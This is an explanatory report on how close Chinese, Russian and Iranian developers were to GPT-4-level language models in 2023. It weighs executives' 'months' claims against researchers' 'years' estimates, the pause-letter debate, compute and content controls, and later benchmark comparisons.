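# How close China, Russia and Iran were to GPT-4-level AI in 2023, and what content controls had to do with it

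## GPT-4 and what it would mean to match it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that can answer questions and write prose and computer code. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and it outperformed every existing language model on all the standard tests OpenAI reported. People debating whether to pause or regulate AI began to ask how soon other countries could build something as good, most often China, sometimes Russia and occasionally Iran. Their estimates ranged from months to years. China's government restricts what may appear online, and during 2023 it extended those restrictions to AI-generated text and images. Observers disagreed about whether these controls would hold Chinese developers back.

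### What OpenAI released

OpenAI at first limited access to the model. According to its announcement, *GPT-4*, subscribers to the paid version of its chatbot ChatGPT could use it up to a cap, and software developers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI said the difference from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could be subtle in casual conversation. The difference was clearer on harder tasks. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and 67.0% and 48.1% on a set of short programming tasks.

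Researchers call a fixed set of questions or tasks like these a benchmark, and a single benchmark is weak evidence that a model matches GPT-4. When GPT-4 was released, a specialised system already beat it on one reading-comprehension test, scoring 88.4 points to GPT-4's 80.9, but that did not show that the system's makers had matched OpenAI. "GPT-4-level" therefore means performing about as well as the GPT-4 of March 2023 across a broad set of tests. Foreign developers also could not count on GPT-4 being much weaker in their own languages. When OpenAI translated MMLU into 26 languages, GPT-4 did better in 24 of them than earlier models had done in English.

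### How developers make such a model

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers feed it passages from an enormous body of text, the training data, and have it predict the next word or word fragment. A training program compares each prediction with the text that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that text more probable. Repeating this over a large part of the public internet produces a model that can handle grammar, facts, arithmetic and code. The parameter count measures a model's size but is by itself a weak guide to its ability, since a huge model with too little training can do worse than a smaller one with more.

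Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in this process. For a standard language model, it is roughly six operations per parameter per word fragment of training data. Outsiders who don't know the number of parameters or the amount of data can instead estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. OpenAI published none of these figures for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The research group Epoch AI used the chip-based method to estimate about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a figure it marks as low-precision.

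Much of the argument about national gaps rightly focuses on compute, which can be used to predict a model's error. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from much smaller models, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where L is the error, C the compute, b a negative exponent and c a floor below which the error does not fall. But OpenAI found some abilities hard to predict, and the curve holds only for one training method. Developers with better methods get the same error with less compute.

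Compute also gets cheaper and more plentiful. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single site could complete more than twenty training runs of GPT-4's size in a month. In early 2023, a run of that size put a developer among the makers of the world's most capable general-purpose models, but it would not have done so three years later.

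Fine-tuning follows the long first stage. It is a shorter round of training on selected examples and on human judgements of which answers are better. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's account of the model's risks, reports that OpenAI used fine-tuning to make the model refuse certain requests, after removing some sexual material from the training data. Limits on what a model may say are thus an ordinary part of building one in the United States too. OpenAI found that exam performance came mainly from the first stage and that fine-tuning did not improve it. Fine-tuning mostly changed how the model responded to users.

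OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameters and let people use the model only through its own services. Some other developers publish their models' parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that anyone can download, run and fine-tune such an open-weight model, and that the developer cannot recall it. According to the report, the resources needed to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Users of an open-weight model avoid most of that cost, so a laboratory can run a strong model that it could not have afforded to train.

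### Three ways to state a gap

People who compare countries use the difference in test scores between their best models, the ratio of the training compute behind those models, or the time lag. The time lag is the number of months between one country's first model at a given level of ability and the other country's first model at that level. The three can point in different directions. Take two invented countries, North and South, and a single test:

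| Model | Release | Score out of 100 | Training compute (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | January, year 1 | 80 | 10 |
| North 2 | January, year 2 | 86 | 100 |
| South 1 | January, year 2 | 80 | 5 |
| South 2 | July, year 2 | 86 | 40 |

In January of year 2, South's best model is six points behind North's, has had a twentieth of the compute, and has reached 80 points exactly a year after North did. The score makes South look close, while the compute ratio makes it look hopelessly behind. The ratio exaggerates the difference in ability, because South's developers had another year of published research to draw on and needed only half as much compute as North 1 to get the same score. By July the score gap is zero, and a newspaper could fairly report that South has caught up on the test. But South got there six months after North, which may have a third model almost ready.

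*US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) describes a 2.7% difference in performance as "near parity", but readers can't work out from that percentage how many months separate the two countries. Epoch AI has reported a different gap in both time and performance. In 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

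For a dispute about a six-month pause, the time lag is the most useful of the three because it can also be measured in months. Its serious drawback is that nobody can observe it until the second country matches the first. Anyone who gave a figure for China's distance from GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 was therefore making a forecast, usually from scores on a few tests or guesses about chips.

A country's lag also depends on whether matching GPT-4 means training an equivalent model or releasing one. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then tested and adjusted it for about seven months before releasing it to the public. If a rival released its equivalent as soon as training ended, it would be about seven months further behind in training than the release dates suggest.

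To offer a model to the public after building it, a developer needs enough chips to answer millions of requests. OpenAI warned when it launched GPT-4 that it expected to be severely short of capacity. In China, from August 2023, a provider also had to satisfy the regulator of online content.

Building the next model is harder still. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compete. They can reproduce the leaders' methods or train on text generated by the leaders' models. Epoch AI estimates that training on this text could shrink a tenfold disadvantage several times over without removing it, though it calls this estimate weak. Both approaches help a developer follow the leaders, but to overtake them it would have to find new methods faster than richer competitors, and Epoch AI sees little reason to expect that. A country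 could therefore reach GPT-4's level reasonably soon and still be unable to build its successor, particularly if US export controls on advanced AI chips limited its compute.

### The pause letter and the objection about rivals

The comparison between countries became pressing with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter was dated eight days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include "all key actors", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

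A common complaint about the pause was that rival states would use the time to catch up. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt opposed it because, he said, it would simply benefit China (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The investor Daniel Petre thought that neither the Chinese nor the Russians would stop (Meyer, 2023, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*). Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in an interview that China would probably refuse to join, that it would probably not comply if it did, and that outsiders would struggle to check (Garver, 2023, *Call for Pause in AI Development May Fall on Deaf Ears*).

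The objection to a pause depends not only on whether China would stop but also on how far behind it was, and supporters of the objection were vaguer about that. If American laboratories stopped for six months while Chinese ones carried on at their usual pace, a two-year lag would shrink to a year and a half, which might be acceptable, but a six-month lag would disappear. Li Ang Zhang of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told VOA that after a pause the United States would be "six months behind". It would be six months behind where it could have been, but it would be that far behind China only if the two had started roughly level. Drexel told VOA that the Chinese recognised they were behind on models like GPT-4, and he gave this as a reason why they would refuse to pause.

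The Future of Life Institute responded to this point in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), maintaining that six months was too short for others to catch up and that the pause concerned only the largest training runs. It gave no estimate of how far behind anyone was to support this. The letter had also asked for *at least* six months, and the Institute's argument would not cover a pause that governments kept renewing. However, a rival that learns partly by copying has less to copy while the leader is paused, so the simple subtraction above probably overstates how much a rival would gain.

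Some defenders of the letter rejected the premise that only one side would stop. In the online discussion *FLI open letter*, one participant answered that a pause narrows the lead only if nobody enforces it against competitors. He thought enforcement was feasible for the moment because so few organisations could carry out a large training run, but he was unsure whether that would still be true a year later. Another participant asked how anyone would enforce a pause against a foreign government, and got no worked-out answer. The number of organisations abroad that could already train such a model was therefore important to both camps.

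Garver remarked that it was unclear what the letter's threshold of "more powerful" meant, and Drexel told him that much smaller models could potentially help someone develop dangerous pathogens. The institute suggested training compute as a workable stand-in, although there was no official public figure for GPT-4.

Developers did not pause. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in April that he did not see people pausing the research (Capelouto, 2023, *Microsoft president*). Developers went on to train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more than twice GPT-4's compute, and that xAI's later Grok-3 used about twenty times GPT-4's.

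### Who would be doing the matching

"State-linked" is a loose label for the organisations that train language models in China, Russia and Iran, though much of this argument was about "the Chinese" or "the Russians", as if each country had one programme. In China the label covers government-sponsored institutes such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and also private technology firms such as Baidu and Alibaba, which have their own commercial aims but operate under close state supervision. Some developers fall in between, such as those of the GLM models, which Epoch AI lists under both a company, Zhipu AI, and Tsinghua University. In Russia the two main developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, a large search company. In Iran the work has come from universities and government programmes. A link to the state can thus mean ownership, funding or only dependence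 on official permission, and a government can't necessarily use a private firm's model as it likes.

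## Months behind or years behind: the two views of China in 2023

Well-informed people disagreed in 2023 about how far China's language models trailed America's. Several technology executives thought the gap was a few months, while three researchers who had studied the Chinese models thought it was years. The two sides were often comparing different things, such as the standing of laboratories, the quality of chatbots or the size of models.

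### The case for months

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the best-known estimate of a short gap in an interview with Nikkei Asia in April 2023. According to ThePrint, he saw three organisations "at the absolute forefront": OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). He said the order could change within a year, but the gap was "almost always measured in months, not years". GZERO Media's *Can the US stay ahead of China on AI?* describes a conversation at the Munich Security Conference in which he also put the American lead at months and named both Baidu and BAAI among Microsoft's rivals. In May 2025 he still told senators that the race was close and would probably remain so, according to Tech Brew (2025).

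Smith gave Nikkei Asia a judgement from experience and cited no test scores. His opinion deserves some weight because Microsoft competes with these organisations and presumably watches them carefully. But "months" could mean two or eleven, and the difference matters a lot to someone deciding on a six-month pause.

Robin Li, the founder and chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave a more precise estimate. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. A few weeks later, The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China’s answer to ChatGPT?* reported his view that Ernie Bot trailed ChatGPT by "maybe two months at most", and commented that a six-month pause might be all Baidu needed. However, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so Ernie Bot could have been close to ChatGPT but still far behind GPT-4. One Chinese user, whose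 review The China Project summarised, thought Ernie Bot was better than GPT-3.5 at mathematics, but gave it 65 points out of 100 overall and would have given a score of 90 to GPT-4.

Li sounded less certain when he spoke to his staff on 4 May. Wenxuecity published the speech as *李彦宏内部讲话:也许很快赶上ChatGPT 也许永远赶不上* (2023), roughly "perhaps we will soon catch up with ChatGPT, perhaps we never will". Li said computing power could not guarantee Baidu a lead, because a company can buy computing power but has to develop the ability to innovate itself. He recalled that Baidu had once bid for the research team of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Google paid over $40 million more than Baidu offered and still did not build ChatGPT, and team member Ilya Sutskever left to help found OpenAI. The story is encouraging for a company with less money than Google, but it also implies that Baidu could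 spend heavily and fail.

Baidu made stronger claims for Ernie as the year went on. In June it said, citing a state newspaper's test, that Ernie had overtaken the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in general ability and beaten GPT-4 at several tasks in Chinese. On 17 October Li introduced Ernie 4.0 and told an audience in Beijing that it was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". According to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023), he asked it questions live about buying property and mathematics, and had it write a martial-arts novel. If he was right, China had matched GPT-4 seven months after its release.

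Baidu offered little evidence for this. Its press release (Baidu, 2023) lists improvements in understanding, generation, reasoning and memory but gives no benchmark scores. It quotes the chief technology officer as saying overall performance had risen by almost 30% since testing began in September, but does not explain what he had measured. Only invited users could try the new version. It worked mainly in Mandarin and was less advanced in English, according to ABC 17 News' *Baidu says its AI is in the same league as GPT-4*. Independent tests are much better evidence than a demonstration for which the company picks the questions. By March 2024, online users had criticized Baidu's repeated claims to match or surpass OpenAI, the South China Morning Post reported.

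### Warnings that regulation would help China

Other American executives warned that regulation could give China the lead, but did not estimate the gap. This warning, like the objection to a pause, is much stronger if the gap is small.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the most quoted of these remarks while arguing for regulation at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. According to the transcript (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*), he had already endorsed an agency that would license powerful models and could revoke those licences when Senator Peter Welch asked what perils such an agency might bring. Altman answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and that it might burden small companies and open-source developers. To protect them, he wanted licensing to cover only models above some threshold. He thought a threshold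 based on training compute would be the easiest to write into law, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. His remark about China was advice on how to design the agency and included no estimate of how close China was. Two years later, when a senator asked him directly how close it was, he replied that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time" (Fortune, 2025).

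Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, went further. Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to humanity?* quotes him telling a conference in May 2023 that the United States was in "a relatively precarious position" and that China "is ahead". He was talking about national security, and compared AI with the weapons technologies that countries raced to adopt in the Second World War. At a Scale AI summit for government officials, covered by BNN Bloomberg, he said that China's armed forces had invested at least $1.6 billion in AI in 2020 and that China was spending more on it relative to its defence budget. Wang could have been right that China was ahead in military spending and adoption even if its best language models were years behind.

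Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who said that a pause would benefit China, said in the same interview that people might be understating the risks of AI, Prakash reported. He wanted the industry to agree on safeguards as soon as possible, and doubted that governments could set good ones because so few officials understood the technology. By August, Schmidt and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had lobbied against any American regulation of AI on the grounds that it would slow innovation at home, according to *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up* (Gordon, 2023).

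### What the April survey found

In April 2023 the political scientists Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, and Jenny Xiao, of Columbia University, published *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, the most systematic English-language study of Chinese models then available. It concluded that the performance of the top Chinese models was "not far behind" the best in the West. Two months later, Ding and Xiao were among the leading proponents of the opposite view.

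They examined 26 models released between 2020 and 2022. The list was not exhaustive, but they meant it to include the most significant large language models and multimodal models (which handle images or other media as well as text), judged by parameter count and training compute. For each model they recorded the developers, funding, data, size, compute, test results and terms of access. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories, some of whom had worked on the models, and read Chinese media and online discussions.

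The sample is more mixed than the title suggests. It includes several image and video generators, and a model with only 345 million parameters that was trained on a single chip in minutes. The sample is better evidence of the breadth of Chinese research than of anyone's ability to build a rival to ChatGPT.

Ding and Xiao gave two grounds for "not far behind". One was the size of Chinese models. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Huawei's PanGu-α, with 207 billion, followed in April 2021, and Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, had 245 billion. Ding and Xiao say both Chinese models appeared within a year of GPT-3, although their list dates Yuan 1.0 to October 2021, seventeen months after. BAAI and its partners later announced BaGuaLu, with 14.5 trillion. BaGuaLu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given piece of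 text, so its total is not comparable with GPT-3's.

Ding and Xiao called parameter counts a "rough proxy" for performance, reasoning that models improve predictably as they grow. But Chinchilla, a model from Google's DeepMind, seriously weakens the argument from size, because it showed that more training data could matter as much as more parameters. Ding and Xiao also noted that the competition to build ever larger models had cooled after that result.

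The other ground was test results, which were better evidence. The English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a new record on SuperGLUE, a standard set of English language-understanding tasks. BAAI and Baidu reported better results for their image generators, CogView and ERNIE-ViLG, than for OpenAI's DALL-E, after translating the captions. But many of the 26 models were trained only on Chinese text and tested only in Chinese, so they were hard to compare with Western models. Most of the results also came from the developers themselves.

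The survey supports Smith's view in another way, by showing how much help Chinese developers had from the state. The government had traditionally financed research through grants, but three government-sponsored laboratories now brought together money, computers and researchers from universities and companies:

- BAAI, which dates from November 2018, has the backing of the science ministry and the Beijing authorities. It draws on Tsinghua and Peking universities and on firms such as Baidu and ByteDance. Ding and Xiao thought it China's most ambitious project explicitly aimed at artificial general intelligence.
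- Zhejiang Lab, in Hangzhou, is a joint creation of the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. It took part in BaGuaLu, which the developers trained on a national supercomputer.
- Peng Cheng Lab, in Shenzhen, supplied computing power for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 260-billion-parameter model that was China's largest of the ordinary, non-mixture kind when Baidu released it in December 2021.

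Ding and Xiao suggested that this "big science" approach might suit large models, which are expensive to train. The approach may help explain why Smith ranked BAAI, a non-profit institute in Beijing, alongside OpenAI and Google. But Ding and Xiao also made clear that BAAI's most famous achievement was much less impressive than it looked.

### The case for years

In June 2023 Ding and Xiao joined Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to write *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* for *Foreign Affairs*. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Ding repeated the article's conclusion to the Senate intelligence committee that September. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) quotes the article as concluding that China "trails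 years, not months, behind", which is almost exactly the reverse of Smith's phrase.

The three wrote the article to answer people who feared that regulation would let China pull ahead. According to a summary by Toner's centre, CSET, they considered these concerns overblown. They argued that Chinese developers were too far behind for American rules to put them ahead, and already faced heavier constraints at home. They compared the alarm about China with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength.

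Their main example of exaggeration was WuDao 2.0, which BAAI announced in the summer of 2021. It supposedly had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and an article in *Forbes* hailed it as "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China". The April survey had already explained that WuDao 2.0 was a series of models for different purposes, including a language model, an image generator and systems for combining text with pictures. The language model had an ordinary version with 11 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter system, so outsiders could not assess it. The survey also noted that BAAI had worded the questions on some tests differently, which may have made the scores incomparable with GPT-3's. In June, Ding said in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk,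 that nobody talked about WuDao 2.0 any more.

This example is a good reason to distrust headlines about model size, but it is weaker evidence that China was a particular number of years behind, since a laboratory can exaggerate one model and build a good one later.

The *Foreign Affairs* article also cited the launch of Ernie Bot as evidence. Li presented the chatbot for about half an hour using slides and recordings, and at first only selected users got access. The article treated the recordings as a sign that Baidu did not trust the chatbot to perform live, and reported that users later found it struggled with basic arithmetic and translation. Baidu's shares closed 6.4% down on the day of the launch, a loss of more than $3 billion in market value, according to The Decoder's *Between censorship and innovation*. Li admitted that the product was not perfect and said he was launching it because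 of market demand.

The recordings alone do not show much. *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview* (Feng and Pan, 2023) points out that Microsoft and Google had also avoided live demonstrations of their new chatbots. User reports are more informative, but they conflicted. The China Project found the reception broadly positive, though it noted clumsy answers and rudimentary coding. Gordon describes a viral post that compared what ChatGPT and Ernie Bot said about the best age for a woman to marry. ChatGPT said it depended on culture and circumstances, while Ernie Bot recommended 20 to 25 and added that a woman's value declined daily after that. By July a newer version gave Gordon a more tactful reply. The launch shows that Baidu had hurried out a product inferior to GPT-4, and the later improvement suggests some of its faults were quick to fix.

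The third example concerned BAAI's research. In August 2021 more than a hundred researchers connected with Stanford University published a long paper on the opportunities and risks of large models. BAAI replied the next spring with *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a 200-page review with nearly a hundred co-authors. Within weeks a Google researcher found that it contained passages copied from other papers, and Ding and Xiao count more than ten plagiarised sections in their survey. Journalists suspected that senior staff had handed the writing to graduate students and given them as little as a week for a section. This supports the article's claim that Chinese laboratories were under great pressure to keep up with foreign ones, though Ding and Xiao note that Western institutions face similar pressure to publish. It is little evidence of how good BAAI's models were.

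The stronger argument is that Chinese developers relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting methods published abroad. The *Foreign Affairs* article likened them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. In his Asterisk interview, Ding attributed this reliance to commercial pressure. OpenAI and DeepMind had unusual freedom to experiment, while the best Chinese company laboratories, such as those at Alibaba and Tencent, had to meet commercial targets. They could justify a large investment in something like GPT-3 only after another company had shown that it worked. On this account, Chinese developers could follow quickly and still remain behind.

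Some people in China also thought the country was behind. In March 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said China would have to wait for results comparable to ChatGPT's but did not say how long, according to The Nation's *China’s Race to Become an AI Superpower*.

Ding also told the senators that comparing the best models was too narrow a way to judge a country, because economic growth depended on how widely businesses adopted a technology. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on science and technology, into those that reflect new discoveries and those that reflect adoption. China's average rank was 13.8 for discoveries and 47.2 for adoption, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. If he was right, China could match GPT-4 in a laboratory and still get less economic benefit from it than the United States, though this would not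 lengthen the gap between the two countries' models.

### How the same authors reached both conclusions

"Not far behind" in April and "years, not months" in June look contradictory, particularly when two of the same people wrote both. Much of the difference comes from what they were comparing:

| Who | When | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | April 2023 | BAAI with OpenAI and Google | Months |
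| Li | Spring 2023 | Ernie Bot with ChatGPT | Two months at most |
| Ding and Xiao | April 2023 | Chinese models of 2020–2022 with Western ones | "Not far behind" |
| Ding | June 2023 | Chinese equivalents of GPT-3 with GPT-3 | A year and a half to two years |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | June 2023 | Chinese language models with the best American ones | At least two or three years |
| Li | October 2023 | Ernie 4.0 with GPT-4 | None |

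The survey appeared after GPT-4 but described an earlier period. Its tests of access to the Chinese models were still under way in January 2023, and the latest model it lists dates from 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Those models were usually compared with GPT-3, which was by then more than two years old. By June the comparison was with GPT-4, and Baidu had shown its best rival to ChatGPT. Chinese developers could have improved steadily in those months and still fallen further behind the leader.

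The two publications also measured the gap differently. In the interview, Ding said that Chinese laboratories matched GPT-3 on various benchmarks a year and a half to two years after OpenAI produced it. Their models were therefore close to GPT-3 in test scores, even though they came up to two years later.

The most important difference is between size and usefulness. The survey relied partly on parameter counts, but size alone did not turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. OpenAI had developed a form of fine-tuning called InstructGPT, which made the model better at following instructions and less offensive. Ding said he had seen nothing like it among the 26 Chinese models, though his survey covered only 2020 to 2022 and he might have missed something. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have a model larger than GPT-3 but nothing the public would find as useful as ChatGPT. Few outsiders could check this,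 since Ding and Xiao had found only four models or platforms open to them in January.

How long it would take to close this difference was uncertain. Ding said the idea behind InstructGPT was public and seemed easy to apply, but he suspected that it depended on practical know-how that does not appear in papers. He had told The China Project that Baidu's years of work on language models had given it such know-how about training. His reasoning therefore gave some grounds to expect Baidu to catch up faster than a newcomer.

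These differences do not fully reconcile the two views. The survey already contained the criticisms of WuDao 2.0, the plagiarism affair and the doubts about size, yet it still concluded that the top models were not far behind. The June article gave the same facts more weight. It is the better guide to the question of matching GPT-4, because it covered the right generation of models and did not treat size as ability. Its figure of two or three years is much less secure, because it rests on the opinions of an unstated number of unnamed Chinese researchers and is longer than the lag that Ding had measured for GPT-3.

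### The speakers' interests

Almost everyone who said that China was close had something to gain from people believing it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Smith argued that people should respond to AI's dangers by improving the technology, not by stopping. A commentary in The Dispatch called his warning hypocritical, arguing that Microsoft had helped create Chinese AI. The survey partly supports this, since one of its 26 models, the image and video generator NÜWA, came from Microsoft Research Asia and Peking University.

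Li had shareholders to reassure and a product to sell. AI brought in 656 million yuan (about $91.5 million) in the last quarter of 2023, only 1.9% of Baidu's revenue, according to TechNode (2024). Investors were paying mostly for its future. In March 2024, after claiming parity with GPT-4, Li advised other Chinese companies to stop launching one language model after another, which he called repetitive labour. This advice suited Baidu as the leading company. Other Chinese laboratories also had reasons to play up their results, and Ding and Xiao found that official announcements regularly stressed the superiority of Chinese models over Western ones.

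Wang's company stood to gain if the government bought more AI, and he urged AI companies to work with the armed forces. Schmidt chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that promotes American competitiveness in AI and other technologies (PYMNTS, 2023). The argument that restraining American technology firms would help China predates ChatGPT. A timeline by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, records Schmidt and Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg using it against antitrust action in 2019. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Wang, Andreessen and others went on promoting in Washington the idea of a race.

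The other side also had a stake in the debate, though a less commercial one. Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted the United States to regulate AI, and a large American lead made regulation easier to defend. Toner was also a member of OpenAI's board at the time. Ding had a scholarly position to uphold, since he had argued for years that Americans overestimate Chinese technology. In his testimony, he advised the senators to keep calm and said he expected the American lead to last.

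This doesn't settle who was right, but it does suggest giving less weight to statements made without evidence. That applies to Smith's ranking of BAAI, Li's estimate of two months, and the unnamed researchers' estimate of two or three years. Li's October claim is different because other people could eventually test Ernie 4.0.

### Where the two views part

Test results can settle part of the disagreement. If China was only months behind in 2023, a Chinese model should have matched GPT-4 by about March 2024. A lag of two to three years, if it stayed constant, would put the match between March 2025 and March 2026. The *Foreign Affairs* article described the gap in June 2023 and did not make this forecast. An earlier match would therefore show that the gap was a poor guide to how long China needed, but it would not prove that the article's estimate was wrong at the time.

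A second disagreement is about chips. A developer could understand every published method and still lack the hardware to use it. The *Foreign Affairs* article described the supply of advanced chips as a real obstacle. Li thought Baidu could buy computing power, but that depended on the United States continuing to allow the sale. A Bernstein Research analyst whom Gordon interviewed took a middle position, saying that Chinese companies could manage with chips two generations old, but not ten.

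The two sides also disagreed about whether China would catch up if American developers paused. Schmidt assumed that Chinese developers would keep their pace and so gain on the leaders. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought that Chinese developers would probably slow down too, since they would have less foreign research to copy. In that case, even a gap of a few months might not close.

Finally, they disagreed about the effect of China's content controls. Schmidt had claimed in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that Chinese AI companies already faced much stricter rules than American ones, and that the rules on speech were especially hard to reconcile with a program that will write about anything. Even some opponents of American regulation agreed with them. The actor and technology investor Ashton Kutcher, whom Fox News quoted alongside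 Wang, said that China could not risk a model with unpredictable output, and that the changes needed to control the output could make the model worse.

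## What test results show about China's gap

Chinese organisations were testing GPT-4 against Chinese chatbots within months of its release. They generally found that the best Chinese models trailed GPT-4, though by much less in Chinese than in English. Later data suggest that China's lag was somewhere between the "months" and the "years" claimed in 2023. On the best available measure, a Chinese company released a model about as capable as GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4, though that date is uncertain by several months.

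### Chinese tests in 2023

In mid-2023 the Xinhua Institute, a think tank affiliated with China's state news agency, compared four Chinese chatbots with two OpenAI models. Baidu's Ernie Bot came first among the Chinese chatbots but behind both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. According to the South China Morning Post, the other Chinese chatbots were Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, iFlytek's SparkDesk and SenseTime's SenseChat. The tasks covered basic language skills, common sense, logical reasoning and knowledge of subjects such as physics, finance and literature. The institute also assessed how much each chatbot could help people such as journalists, lawyers and designers with their work.

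The Chinese group CLUE ranked the models differently on its SuperCLUE benchmark. The top Chinese model was Smart Brain, from the cybersecurity firm Qihoo 360, followed by SparkDesk. Both ranked below GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude, a model from the American start-up Anthropic.

Two Chinese organisations, one of them tied to the state, placed every Chinese chatbot they tested behind GPT-3.5. This is hard to reconcile with Baidu's claim in June that Ernie had overtaken the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. It also suggests that Robin Li's estimate of a two-month gap was much too short, because GPT-3.5 had by then been public for more than half a year. The results don't settle which Chinese company was ahead, because the two tests disagree and the Xinhua Institute admitted to "a certain degree of subjectivity".

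Other researchers built large sets of exam questions in Chinese. Many Chinese developers adopted C-Eval, which has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 disciplines, at levels from middle school to professional qualifications. *WisdomBot* (2025), which describes a Chinese model for education, notes that even GPT-4 had significant room for improvement on C-Eval. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *M3KE*, tested open Chinese models with between 335 million and 130 billion parameters on 20,477 questions from 71 tasks, ranging from primary school to college level. Zeng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models*, instead had models write out their answers, which is closer to what people want from a chatbot than multiple choice. Their test covered six fields, including China's medical, judicial and accountancy exams, and was scored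 automatically. But both teams designed their tests for Chinese models and used Chinese material, so the results are more useful for comparing Chinese models with each other than for measuring their distance from GPT-4.

By the end of 2023, Chinese experts could more plausibly say that the country had caught up with GPT-3.5. One was Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who had previously run laboratories at Baidu's research arm. According to Global Times' *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (2023), he told a conference on 23 December that the top domestic models had reached the level of GPT-3.5 and that the gap with GPT-4 was narrowing. His remark implied that no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, although Baidu had claimed two months earlier that Ernie 4.0 did. The article cites no test results for his assessment, but later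 data support it.

### Two comparisons with newer models

The most detailed comparison of this generation came from the University of Hong Kong. Li, Jiang and Liu (2025), in *AI Development and Innovation*, tested 16 models in English and 14 in Chinese, none of them newer than the first half of 2024. They used more than 800 closed questions in English and 1,300 in Chinese, marked against reference answers, plus roughly 200 open-ended questions and 200 safety prompts in each language. At least three native-level speakers with relevant degrees rated each open-ended answer on a seven-point scale, and at least two rated each response to a safety prompt.

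The team combined the results into one score. After asking nine experts how much each area should count, they weighted language ability at about 41%, subject knowledge at 32%, and safety at 27%.

| Model | Score in English | Score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 73.7 | 70.0 |
| Ernie-Bot 4 (Baidu) | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.3 | 57.4 |
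| Tongyi Qianwen 2 (Alibaba) | 67.9 | 73.0 |
| Spark 3 (iFlytek) | 61.5 | 69.1 |

Ernie-Bot 4 beat both versions of GPT-4 in Chinese and was nearly level with the older one in English. The English result is weaker evidence of ability than it seems, because more than a quarter of the score is for safety. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 75.3 in English, ahead of GPT-4, helped by one of the best safety results.

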